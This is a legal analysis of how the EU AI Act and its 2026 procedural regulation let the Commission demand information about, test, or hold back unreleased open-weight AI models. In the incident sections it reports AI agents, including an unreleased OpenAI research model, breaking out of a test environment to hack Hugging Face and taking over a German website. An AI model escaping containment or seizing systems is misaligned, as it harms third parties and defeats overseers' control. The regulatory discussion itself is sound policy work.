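Instead of deadlines, the Commission relies on closer attention to non-signatories. They may receive more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the lifecycle, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. This could in principle let the Commission examine a non-signatory's model earlier than a signatory's. But it depends on the AI Office choosing to ask, and the AI Office is least able to anticipate releases from the developers it knows least about.

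### What the AI Office knows before release

At the start of training, the AI Office can know that a particular provider is building a model above the threshold and roughly how large the training effort will be. The office then knows whom to contact and often has months to do so. But it can infer very little from this about whether the model will be dangerous, because two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in, for example, their ability to find flaws in software.

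The documents required during training add mainly general information about how the company handles risk. Serious incidents are an exception, because signatories must report them throughout the model's lifecycle. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. The regulator can thus learn of a model that breaks out of a test environment before anyone outside the company has used it. The results of the full risk assessment, which are the most important information for a decision on open weights, need not arrive until release.

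In practice the AI Office knows more than this minimum. According to the European Commission, the office has been receiving information from providers and holding technical talks with them since 2025, and most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. A company in regular contact with the office may well mention that it plans to publish weights, but it can also keep quiet about it. Mätzler reports that the office has also set up a whistleblower tool, which an employee worried about a coming release could use.

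Events in summer 2026 suggest some caution about relying on what companies volunteer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story on OpenAI notifying the EU of the hack under the Act, so the dispute may be about who heard first. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed insufficient and sent both companies requests for information.

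Those requests concerned security incidents, and as far as the reports show, neither company was about to publish the weights of the models involved. But both had signed the Code and had good reason to cooperate, and the office still had to ask them for more information. With an open-weight model, the office would have to ask before the weights were uploaded, when the provider may have told it only how much computation the training will take.

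## The view that the Commission can order a model held back

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and test models instead of relying on what providers volunteer. Article 5(3) of its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, also lets it order emergency interim measures before it opens a case, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation, which also governs Commission evaluations and fining proceedings, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

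The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, strongly supported the power when the Commission consulted on a draft. Its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), argues that credible product safety law requires such a power. PPC Land, a news site, also took the draft to mean that the Commission could pull a model off the market before formally finding a breach, in *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026). Neither discusses unpublished weights, but the wording fits them.

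### Demands for documents and answers

The Commission needs evidence for an emergency order, and it would normally start gathering it with a request for information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documentation drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. The scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the office, can also prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

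Suppose a company has notified the Commission of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and has told journalists that the weights will be public by the autumn. The Commission could ask for what the notification left out, such as the test results so far, the planned safeguards and the exact release date. It can hardly judge whether the safeguards are adequate without knowing how the company will release the model, though the company might object that its release plans are its own business.

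The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline. Under Article 13 of the procedural regulation, the Commission must take account of all the interests concerned when it sets the deadline, and it may grant an extension if the provider makes a reasoned request before the deadline passes.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives the maximum fine for refusing information or access to a model as 1% of turnover or 7.5 million euros. But the European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets a single maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, which covers both refusals as well as breaches of the provider's main duties.

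### Testing the model before the public can

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

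The systemic-risk ground is more useful when a release is only weeks away, because the office can use it without first requesting information and finding the answers insufficient. It applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. In its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), the tech industry association CCIA Europe asked for the regulation to describe access to a model as a last resort, but the final text does not.

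Article 92 allows access through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the procedural regulation spells out what this can include:

- the model's weights;
- internal access, up to and beyond the levels that the provider's own employees have;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
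- access to inspect and change the state of the system while it is running.

The Commission's decision must specify the means of access and the deadline, and it can set minimum speeds so that slow connections do not delay the tests. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity. Uuk supports this because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

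Access to the weights matters most for a model that the provider is about to publish. Testers using an API see the model with its safeguards in place, while testers with the weights can do anything a competent downloader could, including training the model further to remove its refusals. Uuk asked the Commission to state explicitly that testers can examine a model without its safeguards. The final text does not mention this, but its references to internal access and to all elements necessary for the evaluation probably cover it.

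BSA (2026), the submission of a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that access to weights lets testers fine-tune and repurpose a model, which it said goes far beyond what a regulator needs. It added that weights are valuable trade secrets and a target for state-backed thieves. These concerns are serious for a company that plans to keep its weights on its own servers, but much less so for one that is about to publish them, although an early leak would still deprive that company of the chance to change its mind.

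BSA also asked what access to hosting infrastructure could mean for an open-weight model running on thousands of machines that belong to other people. That problem barely arises before release, because the model runs only on hardware the developer owns or rents. If a cloud company owns the hardware, the developer may still lack the authority to give the Commission access.

The Commission can therefore learn a lot about an unreleased model, but Article 92 does not require the provider to wait for the results. A provider that gives full access and then uploads the weights before the evaluation ends has not obstructed it. The Commission could respond by asking the provider under Article 93 to restrict the model, or by using the interim measures in Article 5(3).

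### The conditions for an interim order

EU legislators had already given the Commission power to order interim measures in at least two other fields. The European Union's *Interim Measures in Antitrust Investigations* (2022), a paper for the OECD, explains the competition law rules. Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces the relevant article of the Digital Services Act. The table compares both sets of rules with the procedural regulation.

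| | Competition law | Digital Services Act | Procedural regulation under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 | Article 70 | Article 5(3) |
| Who adopted it | The Council | Parliament and the Council | The Commission |
| When the Commission can act | After opening proceedings | In the context of proceedings | Before opening proceedings |
| Damage it must fear | Serious and irreparable, to competition | Serious, to users of the service | Serious, to health, safety or other public interests covered by the Act |
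| Breach of the law | Prima facie finding | Prima facie finding | Prima facie finding |
| Duration | A specified period, renewable | A specified period, renewable | No rule |

Article 5(3) requires urgency. According to the European Union's paper, a measure is urgent in competition law if it must take effect before the final decision to prevent the damage. The harm does not have to be imminent. The Commission took this position in 2019 in its case against the chipmaker Broadcom, where it expected competitors to lose ground over months and years. If EU courts apply the same test here, a planned upload of weights should meet it, since no later decision could undo the upload. Urgency would be much harder to show for a model that is still in training and that the developer has no evident plan to release.

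The Commission must also show a risk of serious damage. Unlike in competition law, it does not have to show that the damage would be irreparable, though with published weights it often could. CCIA Europe wanted a requirement for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk, but the Commission did not add one. A purely hypothetical danger would still probably not be enough, because competition law requires a tangible or sufficiently probable risk. The Commission would therefore need some evidence about the particular model, such as test results showing that it can find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

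The Commission must also make a prima facie (at first sight) finding of an infringement of the AI Act. The EU courts have held in competition cases that serious doubts about whether a company's conduct is lawful are enough, and that the Commission need not show that a breach is more likely than not. This is a low standard of proof, but the Commission still has to identify a breach.

The Commission can use this power only before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, because investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious risk may emerge during one. The limit does little harm for a first release, where the Commission would want to act early anyway. But the Commission could lose the power by opening formal proceedings too soon. If it opens proceedings in May over missing tests and learns in June that the provider is about to publish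 the weights, Article 5(3) as worded no longer applies.

Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that the power covers models already on the market. The final text does not confirm this, but its use of the word "including" shows that keeping a model off the market is only one example of a possible measure. If a model is hosted but its weights are still private, the Commission could argue that it may also order the provider not to publish them.

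### Which breaches could exist before release

Danger alone does not justify an interim order. Suppose a company trains a biology model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold for systemic risk, and the model turns out to give real help with making a pathogen. If the Commission has not designated the model, the company has no duty under Article 55 to test it or reduce systemic risks. Publishing it could be reckless without breaching any of the Act's rules for models. Before issuing an interim order, the Commission would have to designate the model and then find a breach of the duties that follow from designation.

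A company whose model is in the systemic-risk class can breach the Act before release, at least on the Commission's view that duties begin during training. The easiest breach to prove is a failure to notify. If a company knew for months that its model would cross 10^25 FLOP and never told the Commission, its own computing records may be enough to prove the breach. Connecting the breach to the danger is harder. In competition law, the damage must result from the conduct, and a missing notice does not make a model more dangerous. The Commission could reply that notification is meant in large part to let it examine a model before the public can download it, and that the company deprived it of that chance.

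Inadequate testing or mitigation is much more closely connected to the danger. If a company planned to publish a dangerous model whose only safeguard was refusals that users could remove, the Commission would have a good argument that the company was breaching its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

The company's best answer is that its work is unfinished and any breach before release is only planned. It can say, for example, that it will run the missing tests next week or that it has not yet chosen its final safeguards. Article 5(3) requires a finding of "an infringement" and does not mention a threatened one. The Commission can reply that, under its guidelines, the duty to assess and reduce risks is continuous, so a company that is far behind with its tests is already in breach. This reply is convincing if the company intends to upload the weights on Friday and has done no serious testing,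 but weaker if the release is months away.

The Commission may find it easiest to rely on a breach that arises during its own investigation. Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 92 similarly requires it to give access to the model. A provider that refuses has breached the Act, whatever its model can do. If the Commission asks for the results of tests on whether a model can help with cyberattacks, sets a deadline and gets no answer, it has the prima facie infringement it needs. It would still need evidence of serious damage from another source, such as the provider's earlier models or the scientific panel. The provider's silence might add some weight to that evidence but would not prove that the model is dangerous.

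A provider can also breach Article 55 well before release by storing the weights carelessly, because the article requires adequate cybersecurity for the model. The obvious remedy would be to protect the weights properly. An order against publishing them would make sense only if publication itself carried a serious risk.

A provider can avoid all of these breaches and still release a dangerous model. If it notified on time, answered every question, tested with the best available methods and took reasonable measures to reduce the risks it found, the Commission has no infringement to cite. The Commission might still ask for further mitigation under Article 93 after its own evaluation, since that power does not depend on a breach.

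### No end date and few rights of defence

Unlike the rules in competition law and the Digital Services Act, Article 5(3) sets no limit on how long an order may last. The Commission could in principle forbid a release without setting an end date or opening proceedings. A court would probably insist on some limit, because an order with no end date and no proceedings to follow is hard to describe as interim.

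The procedural regulation also gives a provider that receives an interim order no right to be heard or to see the Commission's file. Article 7 gives providers at least 21 days to respond in writing, but only to preliminary findings in a case that may lead to a fine. Article 8 lets them see the file only after the Commission has sent those findings.

The Act itself fills part of this gap. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists Article 94 as covering the procedural rights of providers of general-purpose models. Article 94 applies Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on product checks, to these providers. Under Article 18, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. The authority can skip this step if health, safety requirements or other public interests make the measure too urgent, but it must then hear the company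 as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

Article 5(3) uses nearly the same words for its own grounds of urgency, which may explain its odd reference to damage to "safety requirements". CCIA Europe complained that the draft left out the right to be heard in Article 18(3), and asked the Commission to add it if the power stayed. The Commission did not, but an implementing regulation cannot take away a right that the Act grants. The safest reading is that the provider gets a hearing, though in an urgent case it may come only after the order.

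Competition law gives companies far more protection. Before an interim order, the Commission must open proceedings, send its objections in writing, give access to the file and hold an oral hearing if the company asks for one. In the Broadcom case this took almost four months, from 26 June to 16 October 2019. A developer can upload weights in an afternoon, so a procedure of that length would usually be too slow to stop a release. That is a reason to allow a short procedure, but it does not explain why the regulation has no rule on duration.

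### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that the draft would open weights and hosting infrastructure to inspection and give providers at least 14 days to answer preliminary findings. The final text is more favourable to providers on several points.

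| | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of access | A long, open list, including everything employees can access | Similar list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
| Logs of the Commission's access | Providers can be told to disable and remove logging | Providers can be told to disable logging |
| Outside experts | No duty to declare interests | Experts must declare interests, and providers may comment on their suitability |
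| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Still possible, without those words |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open, on the same conditions | No change of substance |

CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and got three. The final wording on interim measures is almost identical to the draft quoted in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. So the Commission kept the power to order such measures, although an industry association had told it the power was unlawful, and declined to extend it as Uuk had proposed.

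CCIA Europe objected partly on practical grounds, warning that an interim order might affect many products built on a model and might be technically unworkable, especially for open-source models. This is a good argument against trying to remove a model whose weights are already public. But before a first release, no outside products depend on the model, and the provider can comply by not uploading the weights. This weakens the practical objection but not the legal one.

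### No separate fine for defying an order

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine providers for breaching the Act's relevant provisions, refusing information or access, or failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. It does not list defying an interim order. If a provider published the weights despite such an order, the Commission could fine it for the breach that led to the order, and would probably consider the defiance when setting the amount. But if there turned out to have been no breach, it is unclear what the fine would be for.

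Article 101 and the procedural regulation both mention periodic penalty payments, which grow until a company complies. Neither specifies when the Commission can impose them or how high they can go. Uuk pointed out this gap in the draft, and it remains in the final text. In the Broadcom case, by comparison, the Commission could have imposed up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. Daily penalties would in any case work poorly against a provider that had already published its weights, since it could no longer comply.

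The Commission could partly solve this problem by combining the interim order with a request under Article 93 to restrict the model's availability. A provider that ignores the request can be fined, if Article 93 covers unreleased models.

### Whether the Commission could give itself this power

The procedural regulation is an implementing act, a measure the Commission adopts to work out the details of a law under a mandate in that law. It rests on two mandates in the AI Act. Article 92(6) requires the Commission to set out "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations", and Article 101(6) requires "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine.

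The rules on access to weights fit the first mandate fairly well. Article 92 already allows "further appropriate technical means", and one would expect an implementing act to specify them, though BSA argued that the rules go considerably beyond the Act. An order that keeps a model off the market is harder to fit under a mandate, because it is not part of testing the model and the Commission can make it only before fining proceedings begin. Recital 2 of the procedural regulation describes the safeguards as being for providers, which counts against calling the order a safeguard on the ground that it protects the public until the Commission can open a case. None of the six recitals mentions interim measures.

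CCIA Europe concludes that the Commission exceeded its mandate and should have deleted Article 5(3). It reads the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation as allowing interim measures only for AI systems, and argues that an implementing regulation cannot add powers missing from the underlying law. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act, which cover enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, include articles on requests, evaluations and measures, but none on interim measures.

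This omission is more significant because the Digital Services Act expressly gives the Commission the power to order interim measures. According to *DSA Recital 142*, these measures are meant to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act less than two years later and borrowed from the Digital Services Act, but they did not copy this power.

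The Commission's best answer comes from the Court of Justice's *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). After the camera maker Hasselblad ended its supply agreement with Camera Care, which sold and repaired photographic equipment, Camera Care asked the Commission to order Hasselblad to resume supplies during the Commission's investigation. The Commission refused, writing that there was no legal basis for such an order. Regulation 17, the competition regulation of the time, let the Commission order companies to end an infringement but did not mention interim measures.

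The Court held that the power to order an end to infringements included the power to take interim measures "indispensable for the effective exercise" of the Commission's functions, rejecting Hasselblad's argument that so broad a power had to come from an express provision. Otherwise, a company's conduct in the meantime could make the final decision "ineffectual or even illusory". The Court required the case to be urgent, with a risk of serious and irreparable damage or a situation intolerable for the public interest. The measures must be temporary, preserve the existing situation and go no further than necessary. The company must keep its essential procedural rights and be able to challenge the order in court.

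This reasoning fits open weights very well, because a recall under Article 93 would have almost no effect once the weights are public. The Commission could argue that the article therefore implies a power to preserve the status quo until it has decided what to request. The member states' committee also supported the procedural regulation, which suggests that governments did not see the power as an obvious overreach. Their support cannot enlarge the mandate, however.

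There are good reasons to doubt that the Court would reach the same result today. The express power in Camera Care was to issue binding decisions, whereas Article 93 refers to requests, even if ignoring them can lead to a fine. The power to impose fines is a poor alternative basis for the argument, because the Commission can still fine a provider after publication. In addition, EU competition law had no express provision on interim measures in 1980, but the legislature has since included one in Regulation 1/2003 and the Digital Services Act. A judge could reasonably conclude that it deliberately left one out of the AI Act.

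Even if the Court accepted an implied power, that power might not match Article 5(3). In its *Ford* judgment of 1984, the Court held that an interim measure must stay within the framework of a possible final decision. The Commission could therefore order a model held back only if Article 93 allows it to restrict a model before release, which is open to dispute. The *Camera Care* conditions would also require a temporary order and a hearing, and Article 5(3) provides for neither. Because an implied power would come from the Act itself, the procedural regulation could describe it but not create it. The regulation also does not cite Article 93 as a legal basis.

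CCIA Europe therefore has the better argument about the two mandates, but *Camera Care* gives the Commission a respectable but uncertain alternative. That alternative is most persuasive when a company has committed a clear breach, such as refusing to hand over test results, and is about to publish dangerous weights. It is much less persuasive if the Commission holds back a model for months because a notification was late.

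Until an EU court rules otherwise, the procedural regulation is valid law and a provider would have to obey an order made under it. The provider could challenge the order in court and ask a judge to suspend it until the judgment. The ruling on suspension could decide the matter in practice, because a provider that won a suspension could publish the weights long before the court decided whether the Commission had the power to stop it.

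## Whether the duties bind a developer before its first release

Most of what the Commission could do before a developer's first release depends on whether the developer already has duties under the Act. The Commission can order a model held back only for a breach, and a developer without duties cannot commit one. A company that has sold hosted access to a model for a year is clearly a provider, but one that has only trained a model and tested it on its own computers may have no duties until it uploads the weights. Lawyers, legislators and the Commission disagree about whether duties apply before then.

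### The texts that leave unreleased models out

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until the AI system or model concerned is on the market or in service. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the exclusion expressly does not cover real-world testing. Article 2(8) makes no exception for large or dangerous models.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model has an exception for "research, development or prototyping activities" that takes the model itself out of the category, whereas Article 2(8) exempts only an activity. Read literally, the definition does not yet cover a model halfway through training, even if the training has already used more than 10^25 FLOP, so such a model cannot be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk either.

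The definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market, so a developer that has only trained a model does not meet it. Recital 97 supports this reading by stating that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* ("When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"), an article from the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, reads these definitions together and finds a structural gap, because the duties to document, test and secure a model and to report incidents all presuppose that it is on the market. Zhang accepts that the Commission could designate an unreleased model as posing systemic risk, but thinks it is very much open to argument whether the duties would then fully cover tests before release. Zhang thinks the legislators had a finished, static model in mind and did not foresee that a model still in development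 could already do many tasks on its own and cause harm.

### The texts that assume a provider before release

Article 52(1) is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. It requires "the relevant provider" to notify the Commission once it becomes known that a model will meet the systemic-risk condition. If nobody is a provider before release, this duty has little effect during training, when a developer usually finds out.

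Article 52(1) would still have some effect on the narrow reading. Suppose a company already sells a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides to train it further, past the threshold. The company is a provider on any reading, so the words "will be met" apply to it. But the narrow reading leaves out the case that recital 112 describes, where early notice helps the AI Office anticipate a release.

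Article 54 raises another difficulty. According to the European Commission's summary, providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The article therefore uses the word "provider" for a company that may not have released anything yet.

A developer can answer that appointing a representative is a condition of release. If it uploads a model without one, it breaks the rule only on the day of the upload, when people are already downloading the file. The same answer applies to the tests that recital 114 expects before release. It is weaker for notification, because the two weeks run from the day the developer knows that the model reaches the threshold, whether or not it is about to release anything.

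The text also allows an intermediate reading. A developer that intends to release its model in the EU could count as a provider for the steps the Act requires before release, namely notification, appointing a representative and the final tests. Article 2(8) would still prevent the Act from regulating how the developer runs its experiments. Telling the Commission how much computation a model will use would be compatible with that limit, because it does not regulate the research. This reading probably fits the articles best, but it gives less support to the Commission's view that a developer must assess and reduce risks from the start of pre-training, because that duty regulates development directly.

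The narrow reading is somewhat stronger when the Commission wants to impose a fine, because EU law requires the rules behind a penalty to be clear enough for a company to foresee what it risks. A first-time developer could point to three provisions that seem to exempt it, and the Commission would have to rely mostly on inference from the Act's other provisions.

### When internal use counts as placing a model on the market

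A developer can lose the exclusion without selling anything. The last example in paragraph 53 of the European Commission's guidelines treats a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The example is the inverse of a sentence in recital 97, under which the obligations should not apply to purely internal processes that do neither.

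This example fits poorly with the Act's definition of placing on the market, which requires someone to "supply" the model for distribution or use on the EU market. A company that keeps a model on its own servers for its own staff has not obviously supplied it to anyone. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law, generally treats a product made for the maker's own use as not placed on the market, unless the relevant law covers own use. The guidelines state that their examples should be interpreted in line with the Blue Guide.

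The rules for AI systems offer another way to bind a developer before release, because they do cover a developer's own use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its staff in Dublin an assistant built on its own unreleased model has arguably put an AI system into service. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The duties for models would then apply.

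The next two sentences of Recital 97 make this conclusion less certain. The first says the exception for purely internal processes applies "in any case", while the second says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. In a dispute, the company would rely on the first and the Commission on the second. The route also depends on use within the EU, so a developer could avoid it by giving the assistant only to staff outside the EU.

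Pistillo proposes that the Act apply from the moment a company deploys a model internally, unless it developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. Work before internal deployment would remain exempt under Article 2(8). Duties could then begin months earlier. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. But a developer that trains and tests a model, then uploads the weights without first using it, would still have no duties until the upload.

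In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. She considers this especially important for AI systems that help create their successors, since companies often use such systems internally. These uses show how vague the Commission's test is. If an unreleased model writes the code for a chatbot that the company sells in the EU, one could call the model essential to the product. The company could reply that its engineers would have written the code without it, only more slowly.

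### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

The break-in at Hugging Face is a real case to which these arguments apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026. Five days later, OpenAI attributed it to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model that it had been evaluating internally. OpenAI's later technical report, which Andrš quotes, attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model".

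The duty to report is fairly clear for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, pointed out that the model had been released in Europe, so OpenAI had to report serious incidents involving it. If the model was already on the EU market when OpenAI ran the evaluation, the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not apply, because it covers only testing before a model is placed on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An incident involving only unreleased models is the obvious case in which the duty might not apply.

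In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis from the think tank cep, Küsters considers only the unreleased model. He concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and the reporting duty in Article 55 covers models on the market. He expects the gap to recur because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

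The Commission has not conceded this. It told MLex that internal use, such as the testing by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Under its guidelines, it could argue that the testing affected the rights of people in the EU, for instance if the agents had reached their private data. But it would be strange to hold that a company places a model on the market by losing control of it, since nobody supplied the research model to Hugging Face and Hugging Face did not receive it as a customer.

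The exception for real-world testing is also hard to apply, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI was not trying to run one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act must not create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. That is a good reason not to stretch "testing" in the exclusion to cover an attack on another company's servers. But even without the exclusion, the Commission would have to explain why OpenAI was already the provider of a model it had never released.

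Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's case-by-case approach did not give enough legal certainty. He thought the Act should be enough to regulate frontier models but would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad.

Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to a Commission official quoted in Foo's Reuters report of 31 July, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Bastians and Herbosch also write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. These accounts conflict with Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, though he may have been right about Parliament and the public, who seem to have depended on what the companies published. His complaint does not show that OpenAI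 breached a duty to report, and OpenAI may not have been required to brief the Commission about the research model at all.

A second incident raised the same doubt. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed an incident report on OpenAI agents that had taken over a German website, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody had explained which obligation the report fell under. OpenAI may have filed it as a signatory of the Code of Practice, or out of caution. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies, and that it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

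The same uncertainty could matter for open weights. Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks out of its test environment in May, and the developer plans to publish the weights in June. On the narrow reading, if the developer has not signed the Code, it need not tell the AI Office about the incident, although few facts would be more useful for deciding whether to intervene.

### Four developers under both readings

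The table shows how the narrow reading and the Commission's broader reading apply to four developers, each assumed to have a new model above the systemic-risk threshold.

| Developer | If duties begin with placement on the market | If duties begin during training |
|---|---|---|
| A lab with other models on the EU market trains a new one | Duties for the older models only | Must notify the Commission and manage the new model's risks |
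| A first-time developer plans to publish its weights | No duties until the upload | The same duties as an established lab |
| A lab runs an EU service with an unreleased model | Duties if this use counts as placement | Duties already apply, whatever the use |
| A developer notifies the Commission, then cancels the release | Never becomes a provider of that model | Bound while it plans a release; unclear afterwards |

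Even on the narrow reading, the Commission can ask the established lab how it complies with the Act for its older models. The answers may reveal a good deal about the lab's testing methods and security in general. But being the provider of one model does not automatically make the lab the provider of the next. The Commission's guidelines require documentation for each model "placed on the market", but the sentence requiring risk assessment applies to each model throughout its lifecycle and does not mention placement.

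Whether the duties apply before release may depend on how the lab built the new model. If it further trained a base model that it already sells, the Commission regards the two as the same model, which is already on the market, so Article 2(8) would no longer apply. Zhang observes that labs usually upgrade existing frontier models rather than train new ones from scratch. Zhang presents this as something the legislators overlooked, but on the Commission's reading it narrows the gap in coverage before release. A lab that starts with a fresh pre-training run can still object that Article 2(8) exempts it.

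A first-time developer has the best case against the Commission because it has no older model, no customers and perhaps no previous contact with the AI Office. To treat it as a provider, the Commission would have to rely on the developer's intention to release the model. That intention is easy to prove if the developer has announced a date and drafted a licence, but much harder to prove at the start of training, when the developer may not have decided what to do with the model.

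Whether the lab that runs a service has placed its unreleased model on the market depends largely on what customers receive. If they type questions into a support chat that runs on the model, the lab has built the model into a system that it makes available, and recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. This is consistent with the narrow reading. If the model only sorts complaints for human staff to answer, the lab can argue that it could provide the service without the model. If the use counts as placement, the lab is a provider before it publishes the weights, and the Commission can treat it like any other company that moves from hosting a model to open release.

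The Commission's reading is hardest to apply to a developer that cancels its release. Notifying the Commission cannot by itself make a company a provider if the definition requires placing a model on the market. But if the duties begin in pre-training and run through the model's lifecycle, it is unclear when they end for a finished model that stays on a server. Someone could still steal the model, and the company could still decide to release it. If cancellation ended all duties, a company could announce one to avoid a request for information, then publish the weights three months later. A rule could keep the duties in force until the developer deletes the model or clearly rules out releasing it, but the Act contains no such rule.

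Zhang expects legislators to develop something like a "quasi-provider", with duties during training and testing that do not depend on release. These duties could include monitoring the model's reasoning, isolating test networks with two layers of protection, and reporting security incidents. The new category would settle whether a first-time developer, or one that cancels its release, has duties under the Act, but the EU would need to amend the Act to create it.

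### What only the Court of Justice can settle

Under the present text, only the Court of Justice can authoritatively decide four questions: whether a first-time developer has duties before its upload, whether an established lab has them for a newly trained model, whether they apply to internal use that no customer sees, and whether they survive a cancelled release. The Commission can state its view on all four in new guidelines, which would tell developers what to expect, but a developer could still challenge that view. The case of the customer-facing chat is clear enough that it hardly needs a ruling.

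The Court cannot take up these questions on its own initiative. A developer could get a ruling most directly by challenging a binding decision, such as a fine for failing to notify, before the EU's General Court. Either side could then appeal to the Court of Justice. But companies have good reasons not to sue, because answering the AI Office's questions is cheaper and they can answer without conceding that they had to. The first developer with a strong reason to sue may be one that the Commission has just told not to publish its weights.

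## Which open-weight models come to the regulator's notice in time

A developer has to notify the Commission of a model only if its training compute passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still contains that figure. If a model stays below the threshold and has a qualifying open-source licence, its provider does not have to give the AI Office a notice or a technical file. Any chance to intervene before release therefore depends heavily on how much compute was used to train the leading open-weight models, and few of them are clearly above the threshold.

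### Training compute of the leading open models

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it was trained on, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Many large open models are now "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count toward the estimate. The European Commission accepts estimates based on a model's architecture.

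DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Six times the active parameters times the tokens is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold of 10^25. The same calculation gives 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP for the model in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

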